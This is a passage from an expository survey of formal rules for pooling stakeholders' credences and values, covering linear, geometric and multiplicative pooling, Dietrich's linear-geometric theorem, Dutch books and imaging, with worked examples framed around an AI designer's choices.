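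Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, apply Field's result to a problem similar to ours. A reader is 40% confident that candidate X will win an election, and an equally well-informed columnist is 80% confident. The reader pools the two figures and adjusts every other opinion by Jeffrey conditioning, then does the same with another columnist's opinion about candidate Y. The order in which the reader opens the columns should not affect the result, but with plain averaging it does. Suppose the reader starts with credence 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only X does, 0.2 that only Y does and 0.4 that neither does, and the other columnist gives Y 60%. Averaging leaves the reader with credence 0.603 in X after one order and 0.61 after the other, while multiplying the odds gives 0.759 in either order. For the opinions about X alone, multiplying odds of 2/3 and 4 gives 8/3, or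 about 73%, where averaging gives 60%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication is the only rule that makes the order irrelevant, treats the two opinions alike, makes no sudden jumps, gives 50% when both people are at 50%, and, at least when the columnist is at 50%, gives a higher result to a reader who started out more confident.

That settles the order in which one person consults others, but external Bayesianity is about whether a group pools before or after everyone learns the same evidence. Multiplication fails there because it counts the shared evidence twice.

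### Evidence that only one party has

Dietrich and List's case for external Bayesianity assumes that the parties have the same information and differ, if at all, only in how they interpret it. For parties with separate information, they recommend multiplication, which they call multiplicative pooling. They imagine a panel of climate experts who each assign probability 0.9 to the claim that greenhouse gases have passed a critical threshold. If each expert started much lower and reached 0.9 on private evidence, the panel has more evidence than any of its members and should be more confident than 0.9. A pooling rule that kept the shared 0.9 would be wrong in this case, even though preserving an opinion that everyone shares seems like a minimal requirement.

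The same thing can happen with moral experience. Suppose A and B both start with credence 0.5 in utilitarianism. A spends a year working in a hospital and B spends a year in a refugee camp. Each has an experience that was four times as probable on the rights-based theory as on utilitarianism, and the two experiences are independent given either theory. A and B now both have odds of 1/4 for utilitarianism, or a credence of 0.2. Geometric pooling also gives 0.2, as if there had been only one experience. A person who had had both experiences would have odds of 1/16, or a credence of 0.059, and multiplying A's odds by B's gives the same result.

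For such cases, Dietrich and List require the result to be the same whether one member learns something privately before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Multiplicative pooling meets this requirement because a private likelihood $L$ enters the product of everyone's credences exactly once. No other rule meets it, because any all-positive credences can be reached from an even split by learning some piece of evidence. If a group of evenly split people move to their actual credences this way, one at a time, the requirement means that each move multiplies the group's result by that person's credences. The final result is therefore the product of everyone's credences, times a fixed factor for whatever the group believed at the start.

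That fixed factor matters when the parties share a starting point. Suppose A and B both start at 0.2, or odds of 1/4, because of a book they have both read, and neither has learnt anything since. Multiplying their odds gives 1/16, as though they had brought separate evidence. Dividing by the shared starting odds once for every party after the first corrects this, and here gives (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/4), or 1/4. An AI can do this only if it knows what its stakeholders believed before their private experiences, and few people could reconstruct that for their moral views. The lessons they drew from those experiences must also be independent. If the lessons of the hospital and the camp both go back to the same religious upbringing, multiplication counts the upbringing twice.

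Geometric pooling can give too little weight to evidence that people gather separately. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same credences about a coin's bias and toss it separately. If one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in 100, the geometric pool of their new credences is what either would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Their combined evidence is 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the sample size. With 50 people, each person's tosses would get a fiftieth of their full weight.

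This explains a puzzle in Igor Douven's computer simulations, in which groups of 50 agents toss a coin privately, update, pool geometrically and repeat. Agents who overreacted to their own tosses ended up more accurate than agents who conditionalized on them, because the overreaction made up for the evidence lost in pooling. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, when everyone pools with everyone, the best policy on average is to treat each head as 50 heads. Pooling by multiplication would avoid the loss, but only if the agents pool once. If they pool, toss again and pool again, it counts the early tosses twice. An AI that consults the same stakeholders every month would soon double-count evidence in this way.

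### Dietrich's six kinds of group

Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019) puts these cases into one scheme, which sorts groups by who learns the evidence and by whether the group's list of possibilities can express it. A group might have credences about tomorrow's weather but none about weather forecasts. A radio forecast of rain then rules out no kind of weather and only makes some kinds more probable, so the group needs a graded likelihood. The same applies to a list of moral theories when the evidence is an intuition.

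Dietrich asks which rules let the group's credences follow Bayes' rule in each case. Dietrich assumes that at least one possibility has positive credence from everyone, that the group spreads its credence evenly over the possibilities if every member does, and that small changes in members' credences make only small changes in the pool. The last assumption applies in every case except the one where members learn only privately and the list cannot express the evidence. Every rule that meets these conditions is a form of weighted geometric pooling, and the cases differ only in the weights.

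| Who learns | The list can express the evidence | The list cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Always everyone | At least one weight above zero | Weights sum to one |
| Always one member alone | Every weight above zero | Every weight is one |
| Any number of members | Every weight above zero | No rule works |

The bottom right cell is empty because the cells above it conflict. Two or more weights cannot all be one and also sum to one. So if some moral evidence reaches all the stakeholders and some reaches only one, no rule that pools only their credences in theories can handle both kinds. Without the assumption about a commonly accepted possibility, the only rules that can remain are those that depend on a single stakeholder, and in four of the six cases no rule remains.

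Dietrich attributes the empty cell to the short list and doesn't take it as proof that groups can't be rational. A group whose list included every piece of evidence it might meet would need only the middle column. Suppose A and B report credences over combinations of a theory, what happened in the hospital and what happened in the camp. A gives zero to every combination that leaves out A's own experience, and B does the same for B's. The geometric pool then keeps only the combinations that contain both experiences, so no evidence is lost, and its credence in utilitarianism is 0.059. Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart pointed out this feature of geometric pooling in 2023. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that someone who reports all those credences has already revealed the evidence, and that asking for it directly would have been easier.

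### Disagreement about what the evidence indicates

A longer list also allows for stakeholders who read the same evidence differently. Dietrich and List exclude them by assuming that all parties agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence is on each theory, though they may disagree about how probable the theories are. Their model case is statistical data about a coin. In ethics, people often disagree mainly about the likelihoods.

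Suppose B still thinks that the intuition against the transplant has probability 0.2 if utilitarianism is true and 0.8 if the rights-based theory is. A has read about evolution and now thinks that people would have the intuition with probability 0.8 whichever theory is true. When both learn that people have the intuition, A's credence in utilitarianism stays at 0.8 and B's falls from 0.2 to 0.059. Because A and B disagree about the likelihoods, an AI has no shared likelihood with which to update a pooled credence in the theories.

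It can, however, pool credences in pairs, each consisting of a theory $t$ and an outcome $e$ (the intuition occurs or it does not). Write $L_i(e \mid t)$ for the probability that party $i$ gives the outcome if the theory is true. The geometric score of a pair is

$$\prod_i \big[P_i(t)\,L_i(e \mid t)\big]^{w_i}.$$

Learning that the intuition occurs, $e = E$, removes the pairs in which it doesn't and keeps the proportions among the rest the same. This holds whether the AI removes those pairs from the pool or each party removes them before pooling, so the two orders agree. The parties don't need to share likelihoods, because each now brings their own to the pool.

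The price appears in the credences before the evidence. To find what the pool implies about a theory, add up its scores over the outcomes:

$$\prod_i P_i(t)^{w_i} \times S(t), \qquad S(t) = \sum_e \prod_i L_i(e \mid t)^{w_i}.$$

The product on the left is the theory's ordinary geometric score. The extra factor $S(t)$ is 1 if all parties with positive weight agree on what the theory makes probable, and less than 1 if they don't. A and B agree on what the rights-based theory makes probable, so its factor is 1. The factor for utilitarianism is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8}$, or 0.8.

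| Credence in utilitarianism | Before the intuition | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| Geometric pool of A's and B's credences in the theories | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Implied by the pool over pairs | 0.444 | 0.333 |

The AI's credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.444 before anyone has learnt anything, because A and B disagree about what utilitarianism would lead us to expect. This is the same loss that comes from dividing a theory, here into "utilitarianism and the intuition" and "utilitarianism without it". Stakeholders could fairly object that their own credences pool to 0.5.

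Keeping 0.5 as the starting credence also causes a problem. If the intuition had not occurred, A would have stayed at odds of 4 and B would have risen to 1, giving a pool of 2/3. An AI that starts at 0.5 and will end at either 1/3 or 2/3 follows Bayes' rule only if it gives the intuition a probability of 0.5. But A gives it 0.8 and B gives it 0.68. The pool over pairs gives it 0.667, slightly below B's figure, which makes 0.444 the right starting point. So a designer has to choose between starting at 0.5, which the stakeholders would recognise, and starting at 0.444, which lets the AI learn consistently.

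### Dutch books for groups

Russell and colleagues want groups to conditionalize because a group that doesn't is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time and that together lose them money whatever happens. Acme's bets on anvils and balloons were an example, and the method is general. Suppose a group's credence in some claim after learning $E$ will be lower than its earlier credence in that claim given $E$. A bookmaker sells the group a bet on the claim at the earlier price, void unless $E$ occurs, and buys it back for less if $E$ does occur. The bookmaker also sells the group a small bet on $E$ at the group's own price, which makes the bookmaker a little money if $E$ does not occur. This would not work on any single member, since each of them conditionalizes. Dietrich extends the argument to private evidence, where the bookmaker only has to learn the evidence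 too and could be a member of the group.

A group that takes this threat seriously has to give up other properties, including marginalisation, which linear pooling has. Russell and colleagues also prove that no rule that commutes with conditionalization can treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike and keep every credence the members share. An example with two members and three theories shows why. The third theory is virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express.

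| | Utilitarianism | Rights-based theory | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| B | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

The group must keep the 2/7 that A and B both give virtue ethics. Their probabilities for the other two theories are swapped, so the group gives each of those 5/14. Now everyone learns that utilitarianism is false. If the group conditionalizes, it gives the rights-based theory 5/9 and virtue ethics 4/9. But A now gives them 2/3 and 1/3, while B gives them 1/3 and 2/3. These probabilities are also swapped, so the rule must give each theory 1/2, which contradicts the result of conditionalizing.

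Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that how much an AI designer should give up to escape the bookmaker depends on what the pool is for, since a rough summary of opinion isn't used to place bets. Even for a group that acts on its pool, the bookmaker argument supports less than it seems to. Russell and colleagues describe a rule that picks some all-positive credences in advance and conditionalizes them on whatever the members are all certain of. This rule is safe from the bookmaker but ignores nearly everything the members think. Geometric pooling responds more to the members' opinions, but it protects Acme from the bookmaker only by overruling every director on the first bet.

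The argument also takes for granted that conditionalization is the right way to learn.

### A different way of learning

Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* (2016) keeps linear pooling with fixed weights but replaces conditionalization with imaging, an update rule that David Lewis introduced in the 1970s. Conditionalization removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the remaining one most like it, or divides it among several.

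In Leitgeb's example, two people are sure that a fruit basket holds either an apple and a banana, or a pear, or just an apple. One gives these credences of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the other gives each 1/3. They then hear that there is no banana in the basket. If they take this to mean that there never was one, they should conditionalize. Their credences in an apple become 1/5 and 1/2, which average 7/20, but averaging first and then conditionalizing gives 1/3.

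Suppose instead that the news comes from someone who loves bananas and would have eaten any in the basket. If the basket held an apple and a banana, it now holds just an apple, so each person's credence in "an apple and a banana" moves to "just an apple". The two people end with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 in an apple, which average 1/2. If their credences are averaged first, each of the two possibilities with an apple gets 1/4, and moving the credence from one to the other also gives 1/2.

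Under imaging, the share of credence that moves from one possibility to another doesn't depend on anyone's credences. Each new credence is a fixed weighted sum of old ones, so averaging before the update gives the same result as averaging after it. The order can matter under conditionalization, which also divides by the probability each person assigned to the evidence, and that differs from person to person. Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that imaging, in its general form, is the only update that preserves averages whatever the weights.

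Leitgeb doesn't offer it as a general replacement for conditionalization. It suits evidence that the world has changed, among people who agree on how such changes go. For the hospital robot, news that the blockade has ended would be a good example. So would a forecast of the robot's own action, since supposing that it enters a room is supposing a change. Leitgeb suggests that advisers who share a utility function could average their forecasts before or after that supposition. An intuition about transplants, by contrast, may be evidence against utilitarianism but doesn't make it false. Someone who learns from the intuition is finding out how things already were. Credences in moral theories therefore need conditionalization, and the problem with linear pooling remains for them.

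### Keeping every average

Stewart and Ojea Quintana drop the assumption that pooling must give each theory a single credence. They keep every possible weighted average of the parties' credences. In the original running example, where A and B agree on the likelihoods, the pooled credence in utilitarianism is the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Conditionalizing every average in that range gives the range from 0.059 to 0.5. If A and B learn first, their credences become 0.5 and 0.059, and the weighted averages of those fill the same range.

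The two orders agree because conditionalizing a weighted average of credences gives an average of the updated credences with different weights. The collection already contains the average for every weighting, so changing the weights does not alter it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that the method also commutes with imaging and with Jeffrey conditioning on shared odds ratios. No rule that returns single numbers can commute with both imaging and conditionalization, because linear pooling is the only such rule that commutes with imaging, and it does not commute with conditionalization. Neither their method nor geometric pooling commutes with Jeffrey conditioning on a shared end point.

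Keeping a range of credences can leave the AI unable to decide how to act. In the earlier example, following the utilitarian advice had an expected advantage of $4c - 1$, where $c$ is the credence in utilitarianism. As $c$ goes from 0.059 to 0.5, the advantage goes from about −0.76 to 1, so the AI needs a further rule to decide. It might choose the option with the best worst case, which means rejecting the advice. But under that rule, the stakeholder most sceptical of an act can block it, and adding stakeholders can widen the range but never narrow it.

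Learning can also widen the range of credences, an effect known as dilation. Suppose A and B both give a claim $H$ a credence of 0.5, but A gives an unrelated claim $X$ 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. They then learn that $H$ and $X$ are either both true or both false. A's credence in $H$ rises to 0.9 and B's falls to 0.1, so the range for $H$ grows from a single point to the interval between 0.1 and 0.9. If they had instead learnt that exactly one of the claims was true, the range would be the same, but A would be at 0.1 and B at 0.9. The AI can therefore foresee that it will be less able to decide about $H$ whichever of the two it learns.

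A designer could avoid indecision by telling the AI to act on the midpoint of the range. But the midpoint is the equally weighted average of A's and B's credences, so the two orders again give different results, 0.2 and 0.279.

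## 1955 to 2021: combining values as well as beliefs

Stakeholders with the same credences can still disagree about what an AI should do, because they want different things. An AI acting for them must therefore combine their values, meaning the utilities they attach to outcomes, as well as their beliefs. It can combine their preferences once and revise the group's preferences as evidence arrives, or it can let each stakeholder revise first and then combine the results. Economists studied how to combine preferences for half a century before they gave much attention to how a group should revise them.

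### Harsanyi's theorem

The founding result concerns people who agree on all probabilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility (the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up) and that the group does the same. One further condition links the group to its members: if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. This is a version of the Pareto condition, which requires a group to respect its members' unanimous preferences. The group's utility for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

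$$U(x) = a_1 U_1(x) + \dots + a_n U_n(x) + b.$$

Suppose outcome $x$ is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, outcome $y$ is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and outcome $z$ is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss between $x$ and $y$ also has an expected utility of 0.5 for each, so both are indifferent between the toss and $z$. The group must be indifferent as well, so its utility for $z$ must be halfway between its utilities for $x$ and $y$. A group that gave $z$ extra utility for treating A and B equally would violate this condition. The same argument applies to any mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, plus a constant, always satisfies the condition.

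The theorem does not determine the weights. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the indifference condition alone permits zero or negative weights, and that the weights can all be positive if the group must also share any member's preference that no other member opposes. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much we know about the people concerned.

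Harsanyi took the theorem to be a new foundation for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen replied that the theorem was hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount. The utilities in the theorem describe how people rank gambles and need not measure well-being, which is what utilitarians want to add up. Even so, philosophers have since applied the formula to moral theories in place of people.

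### Why differing beliefs break it

People who disagree about policy often disagree about facts too. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) therefore gives each member their own probabilities as well as utilities. The group must still have one probability function and one utility function, and must respect unanimous preferences. If the members differ enough, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that the group copies one member's beliefs, one member's values, or both. Under the strongest Pareto condition, no rule meets them.

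*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a version of this result for two people whose probabilities differ and whose utilities are neither the same nor exact opposites, apart from the choice of zero and unit. If the group must prefer whatever both people prefer, its preferences must match one person's in everything. No rule can meet that requirement and also side with either person whenever the other is indifferent.

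This is because the Pareto condition still makes the group's score for an option a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. In a state of the world $s$, A's utility has weight $a_A P_A(s)$ in that sum and B's has weight $a_B P_B(s)$. Suppose $a_A$ and $a_B$ are equal, and A gives a state probability 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. The group then weighs A's utility four times as heavily as B's if that state occurs, and a quarter as heavily if it does not. But a group with a single utility function must use the same relative weights in every state. The ratio stays constant only if A and B have the same probabilities, or if one of them has no weight.

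A designer could accept the shifting tastes and add up the members' expected utilities. Mongin shows that this satisfies every version of the Pareto condition, but the group then has no determinate probabilities of its own. It also still matters whether the group combines before or after learning. If everyone learns $E$, a group that updates its old score weights each member's new expected utility by $a_i P_i(E)$, while a group that adds up the new expected utilities afresh weights them by $a_i$. Linear pooling has the same discrepancy.

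Telling belief from value is difficult in practice. Mongin imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer does not know how to elicit their probabilities and has only their preferences. An AI that learns from people's choices is in a similar position. Someone who would rather be promised $10 if it rains than $10 if it stays dry may think rain is more likely, or may need a taxi only when it rains. The rules in the rest of this section need beliefs and values as separate inputs, and choices alone do not supply them unless people value a given outcome equally in every state.

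### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most economists who discussed the impossibility wanted to keep the group rational and give up part of the Pareto condition. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, gives a separate reason for doing so. People sometimes agree on what to do only because their disagreements about facts and about values cancel out, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

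In Mongin's example, a proposed bridge would link a poor country with old traditions to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if the people agree. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to bring so many goods and newcomers that the old way of life will disappear. The rest of the population want it because they expect only a little traffic, which will make life slightly easier and leave the traditions intact. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat that agreement as a reason to build it.

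The argument is that an observer needs a reason to endorse what people prefer. A preference alone is not a reason, since it may express a passing taste or overlook some consequence. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons for their preferences, which in this case contradict each other. The Pareto condition provides no basis for choosing between those reasons, so unanimous support for the bridge does not show that it is a good idea, though it may be one.

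Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling off the duel 0, and dying −5. Each is 85% sure of winning, so each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel and wants to fight. The average of their beliefs gives each man an even chance, and the average of their utilities is −2 whoever wins, so a group with those averages would call the duel off. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, but not that it should be forbidden. Howard Raiffa had noticed in 1968 that every expert on a panel can prefer one option while their averaged beliefs and utilities favour another, and he trusted the averages.

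Mongin goes further and finds spurious unanimity even where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the old way of life to end, and they put up with the poor being more comfortable to get it. "Sentimentalists" make the reverse trade-off. Mongin would again give their agreement no weight. This seems too strict for an AI that serves stakeholders, because these people all know exactly what the bridge will do and still want it.

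In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that tastes cannot be wrong, but that when two people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would have a group follow a unanimous preference only if everyone could still hold that preference while sharing the same beliefs. The duel fails this test because each man wants to fight only if he believes his chance of winning is above five in six, and no shared belief can give both men that chance.

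### Averaging both beliefs and values

In their 2004 paper on the duel, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also show how to avoid the impossibility by applying the Pareto condition only to options whose outcomes depend on events of agreed probability. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group meets this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities. The coefficients on the probabilities must sum to one, and further conditions make them positive.

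Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities settles what the group believes about disputed ones. The proof relies on events that combine disagreements so that they offset each other. First, if everyone gives an event probability 1/2, each member is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it does not. The group must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability 1/2.

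Now suppose A gives 0.8 to each of two events, $E$ and $F$, and B gives 0.2 to each, but the group gives 0.4 to $E$ and 0.6 to $F$. The theorem assumes that probabilities are finely divisible, so there is an event $G$ whose probability, for each member and for the group, is half that of $E$ plus half that of not-$F$. A then gives $G$ 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, B gives it 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the group gives it 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which contradicts the first step. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that the dependence is linear.

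Gilboa and his co-authors also had a political reason to welcome this result. If combining everyone's beliefs and tastes were impossible, a government elected by a narrow majority might feel excused from representing anyone outside that majority.

But people can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. If a tenth of the balls are white, someone who drew a black ball will say 0.9, and someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1. If both say 0.1, the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the number was certainly even. Linear pooling still gives 0.1, and under the restricted Pareto condition the group would bet based on that probability.

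### The duel before and after the news

A group that averages its members' beliefs and values maximises expected utility at any one moment. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) calls such a group linear-linear and uses a variant of the duel to show that it does not learn as a rational agent would.

There are three possible states. In the first, gentleman 1 is stronger and would win. In the second, gentleman 2 is stronger and would win. In the third, they are equally strong, but gentleman 2 has a superior weapon and would win. Gentleman 1 still values his own death at −5. Gentleman 2 is reckless and values his own death at 0, the same as no duel. Then both learn that gentleman 2 has no superior weapon, which rules out the third state.

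The table lists credences in the order of the three states. The "value" of the duel is its expected utility, and no duel has a value of 0.

| | Utility if 1 wins, if 2 wins | Credences before | Value before | Credences after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1, −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0, 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
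| Linear-linear, learn then average | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Linear-linear, average then learn | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.08 |
| Linear values, geometric beliefs | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

The group's average utilities are 0.5 if gentleman 1 wins and −2 if he loses, so it favours the duel if its credence that he would win is above 0.8. If the men update first and the group then averages their new credences, it gets 0.72 and calls off the duel. If the group averages first and then updates, it gets 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and lets the duel go ahead. Gentleman 1 had given the news probability 0.9 and gentleman 2 only 0.3, so averaging first counts gentleman 1's new opinion three times as heavily as gentleman 2's, while averaging afterwards counts them equally. If the group instead takes a geometric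 average of the men's beliefs, it gets 0.805 in either order, just above the threshold.

A linear-linear group that keeps averaging its members' current views cannot stick to its plans. Before the news, the plan it rates highest is to hold the duel if there is no superior weapon and call it off otherwise. It values this plan at 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.05, compared with 0 for never fighting. But when it learns that there is no superior weapon, it averages again, values the duel at −0.19 and calls it off.

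Such a group is also open to a Dutch book, as Acme's board was. Suppose it pays $83 for a bet that returns $100 if gentleman 1 is stronger, and refunds the $83 if there is a superior weapon. Once the group hears that there is no superior weapon, it values the bet at $72 and will sell it for that, losing $11. To profit even if there is a superior weapon, the bookmaker also sells the group a second bet at the start, which costs $6 and returns $10 if there is no superior weapon. If there is one, the group gets its $83 back but loses the $6. If there isn't, it wins $4 on the second bet and loses $11 on the first, for a net loss of $7.

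Averaging once and then updating avoids both problems, but it lets people gain by choosing when to share evidence. In the running example, someone who knows about the weapons and wants the duel to go ahead would gain by keeping quiet until the group has formed its view.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asked which rules avoid all of this. The theorem covers rules that combine every member's preferences into group preferences, and it has four conditions.

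- Expected utility: each member, and the group, has one utility function and one probability function, and prefers options with higher expected utility.
- Dynamic rationality: when everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
- Minimal Pareto: if all members have the same probabilities for everything, and all are indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
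- Continuity: small changes in the members' preferences make only small changes in the group's.

The members' values stay fixed while their beliefs may vary, and there is always at least one state that no member rules out. The number of states is finite and is not two. Under these assumptions, a rule meets the four conditions if and only if the group's utility and probability have the form

$$U(x) = \sum_i a_i U_i(x) + b, \qquad P(s) \propto \prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i},$$

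where the belief weights $w_i$ are not negative and sum to one. Values combine linearly and beliefs geometrically, so Dietrich calls these rules linear-geometric.

The linear part comes from Harsanyi. When the members share all their beliefs, minimal Pareto is Harsanyi's condition, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Dietrich extends this to members who disagree by using the fact that learning changes beliefs but not values. Whatever the members believe at first, they all become certain of state $s$ if they learn that it is true. The same would happen if each had started out thinking $s$ and another state $t$ equally likely. From that starting point they could instead have learned $t$, and so could people who started with quite different beliefs. Each step leaves the group's values unchanged, so the group has the same values whatever its members believe.

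The geometric part follows Russell and colleagues' argument for beliefs alone, except that the weights must now sum to one. If all members give a state probability 0.3, they are indifferent between a prize paid only if that state occurs and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of winning the same prize. By minimal Pareto, the group is also indifferent, so it too gives the state probability 0.3.

The theorem excludes the case of two states because linear-linear rules pass the test there too. With two states, the only news that rules anything out leaves a single state, and everyone becomes certain of it, so averaging before or after the news gives the same result. (Order still mattered in the running example, which had only two theories, A and B, because the evidence made one theory less probable without ruling it out.) With a single state there is nothing to learn, and the theorem reduces to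 Harsanyi's.

Dietrich prefers minimal Pareto to the much stronger condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler because people can agree for contradictory reasons. Suppose everyone in Britain thinks that leaving the European Union will harm the economy. Some believe that government advisers predicted the harm and are reliable. Others believe that the advisers denied it and were wrong. They agree on the probability that matters for the decision, but their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs about something else. Dietrich calls this indirectly spurious unanimity, and the only sure protection against it is to apply the Pareto condition only when people agree about everything.

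Real stakeholders never agree about everything, so minimal Pareto hardly ever protects them. A linear-geometric AI may overrule them even when they agree on the best option and the probabilities it depends on, as geometric pooling overruled Acme's directors on their first bet. Dietrich conjectures that no acceptable rule satisfies both dynamic rationality and the stronger Pareto condition, unless one member supplies all the group's beliefs. The group's beliefs would have to be both a linear and a geometric average of the members' beliefs, and the two averages coincide in general only if one member has all the weight.

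In the theorem, the value weights $a_i$ and the belief weights $w_i$ are separate, so an AI could give every stakeholder an equal say on values while giving more weight to the beliefs of those who know the subject. If the members' values can change as well, both sets of weights may depend on those values, but neither may depend on anyone's beliefs.

The theorem does not determine the value weights, which matter more in the duel than the order of learning. Suppose the AI first rescales each man's utilities to run from 0 to 1, a common way to make them comparable. For gentleman 1, winning then has a utility of 1, no duel 0.83 and dying 0, while for gentleman 2 winning has a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. The average utility is 0.5 if they duel, whoever wins, and 0.42 if they don't. The group would therefore approve the duel with any beliefs, both before and after the news, whether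 the AI combines the men's views before or after learning it.

### Objections to geometric beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to deriving both beliefs and values from one theorem. They argue that what a group should believe is an epistemic problem, while how it should weigh its members' interests is an ethical one. Different ways of pooling beliefs suit different situations, and the reasons a rule suits a situation need not involve fairness.

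They therefore apply the Pareto condition only where differences of belief hardly matter. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature will almost all give probability 1/2 to its fifth decimal place being even. Applying the condition only to options that depend on such events is enough to make the group's values a weighted sum of its members' values, without constraining the group's beliefs. Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, gets a similar result by applying the condition only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as evidence accumulates.

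An older school of welfare economists, including Peter Hammond, also separated the two problems. They wanted groups to respect unanimity only about final outcomes, once the uncertainty is over. Mongin complained that they never said where the group's probabilities should come from. He also saw merit in the criticism that no outcome is final. For example, winning a duel might lead to a murder trial or another duel.

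The separation is attractive, but it does not remove the question of order. The designer still has to decide whether the group's beliefs should follow Bayes' rule. If they should, the pooling has to be geometric, because a version of Dietrich's theorem also holds for beliefs alone. Pivato and Tchouante's condition for beliefs covers options with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. When each person has a single probability function, this condition leads to linear pooling, so the order matters.

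Another objection is that people may agree only because each lacks what the other knows, as in the urn case. Pivato and Mongin named this "complementary ignorance". Pivato and Tchouante use it to argue against linear pooling and the restricted Pareto condition. They add that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply that condition already knows enough to combine their private information.

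Geometric pooling gives the right answer in the urn case if the two people report credences for all four combinations of balls. As with the hospital and the camp, only the combination that fits what both of them saw keeps a credence above zero, so the group is certain that the number is even. But if they report only their credence that the number is even, geometric pooling returns 0.1, as linear pooling does. Dietrich's theorem for preferences still holds when members learn events privately, provided every belief weight is above zero.

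Longer lists again raise the objection that geometric pooling gives a different answer when someone divides a possibility into finer ones. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group would use the finest possible list from the start, so nobody could divide it further. Dietrich also argues that, in practice, people who become aware of new distinctions tend to revise their old opinions too, so linear pooling would not give stable answers either. This second reply weakens the case for linear pooling but does little to support geometric pooling. When the designers in the earlier example divided consequentialism into two versions, A and B kept all their old opinions, but geometric pooling still changed the result.

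### When everyone shares the facts

The choice between linear and geometric beliefs disappears if the stakeholders have the same factual beliefs. Both rules then simply return those beliefs, and only values remain to be combined. If the value weights are fixed, learning facts commutes with combining values. For an option $f$ that leads to outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$,

$$\sum_s P(s \mid E) \sum_i a_i U_i(f(s)) = \sum_i a_i \sum_s P(s \mid E)\, U_i(f(s)).$$

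On the left, the AI combines the values first and then applies the updated probabilities. On the right, each stakeholder works out an updated expected utility and the AI combines the results. The two sides are equal because they add up the same terms in a different order.

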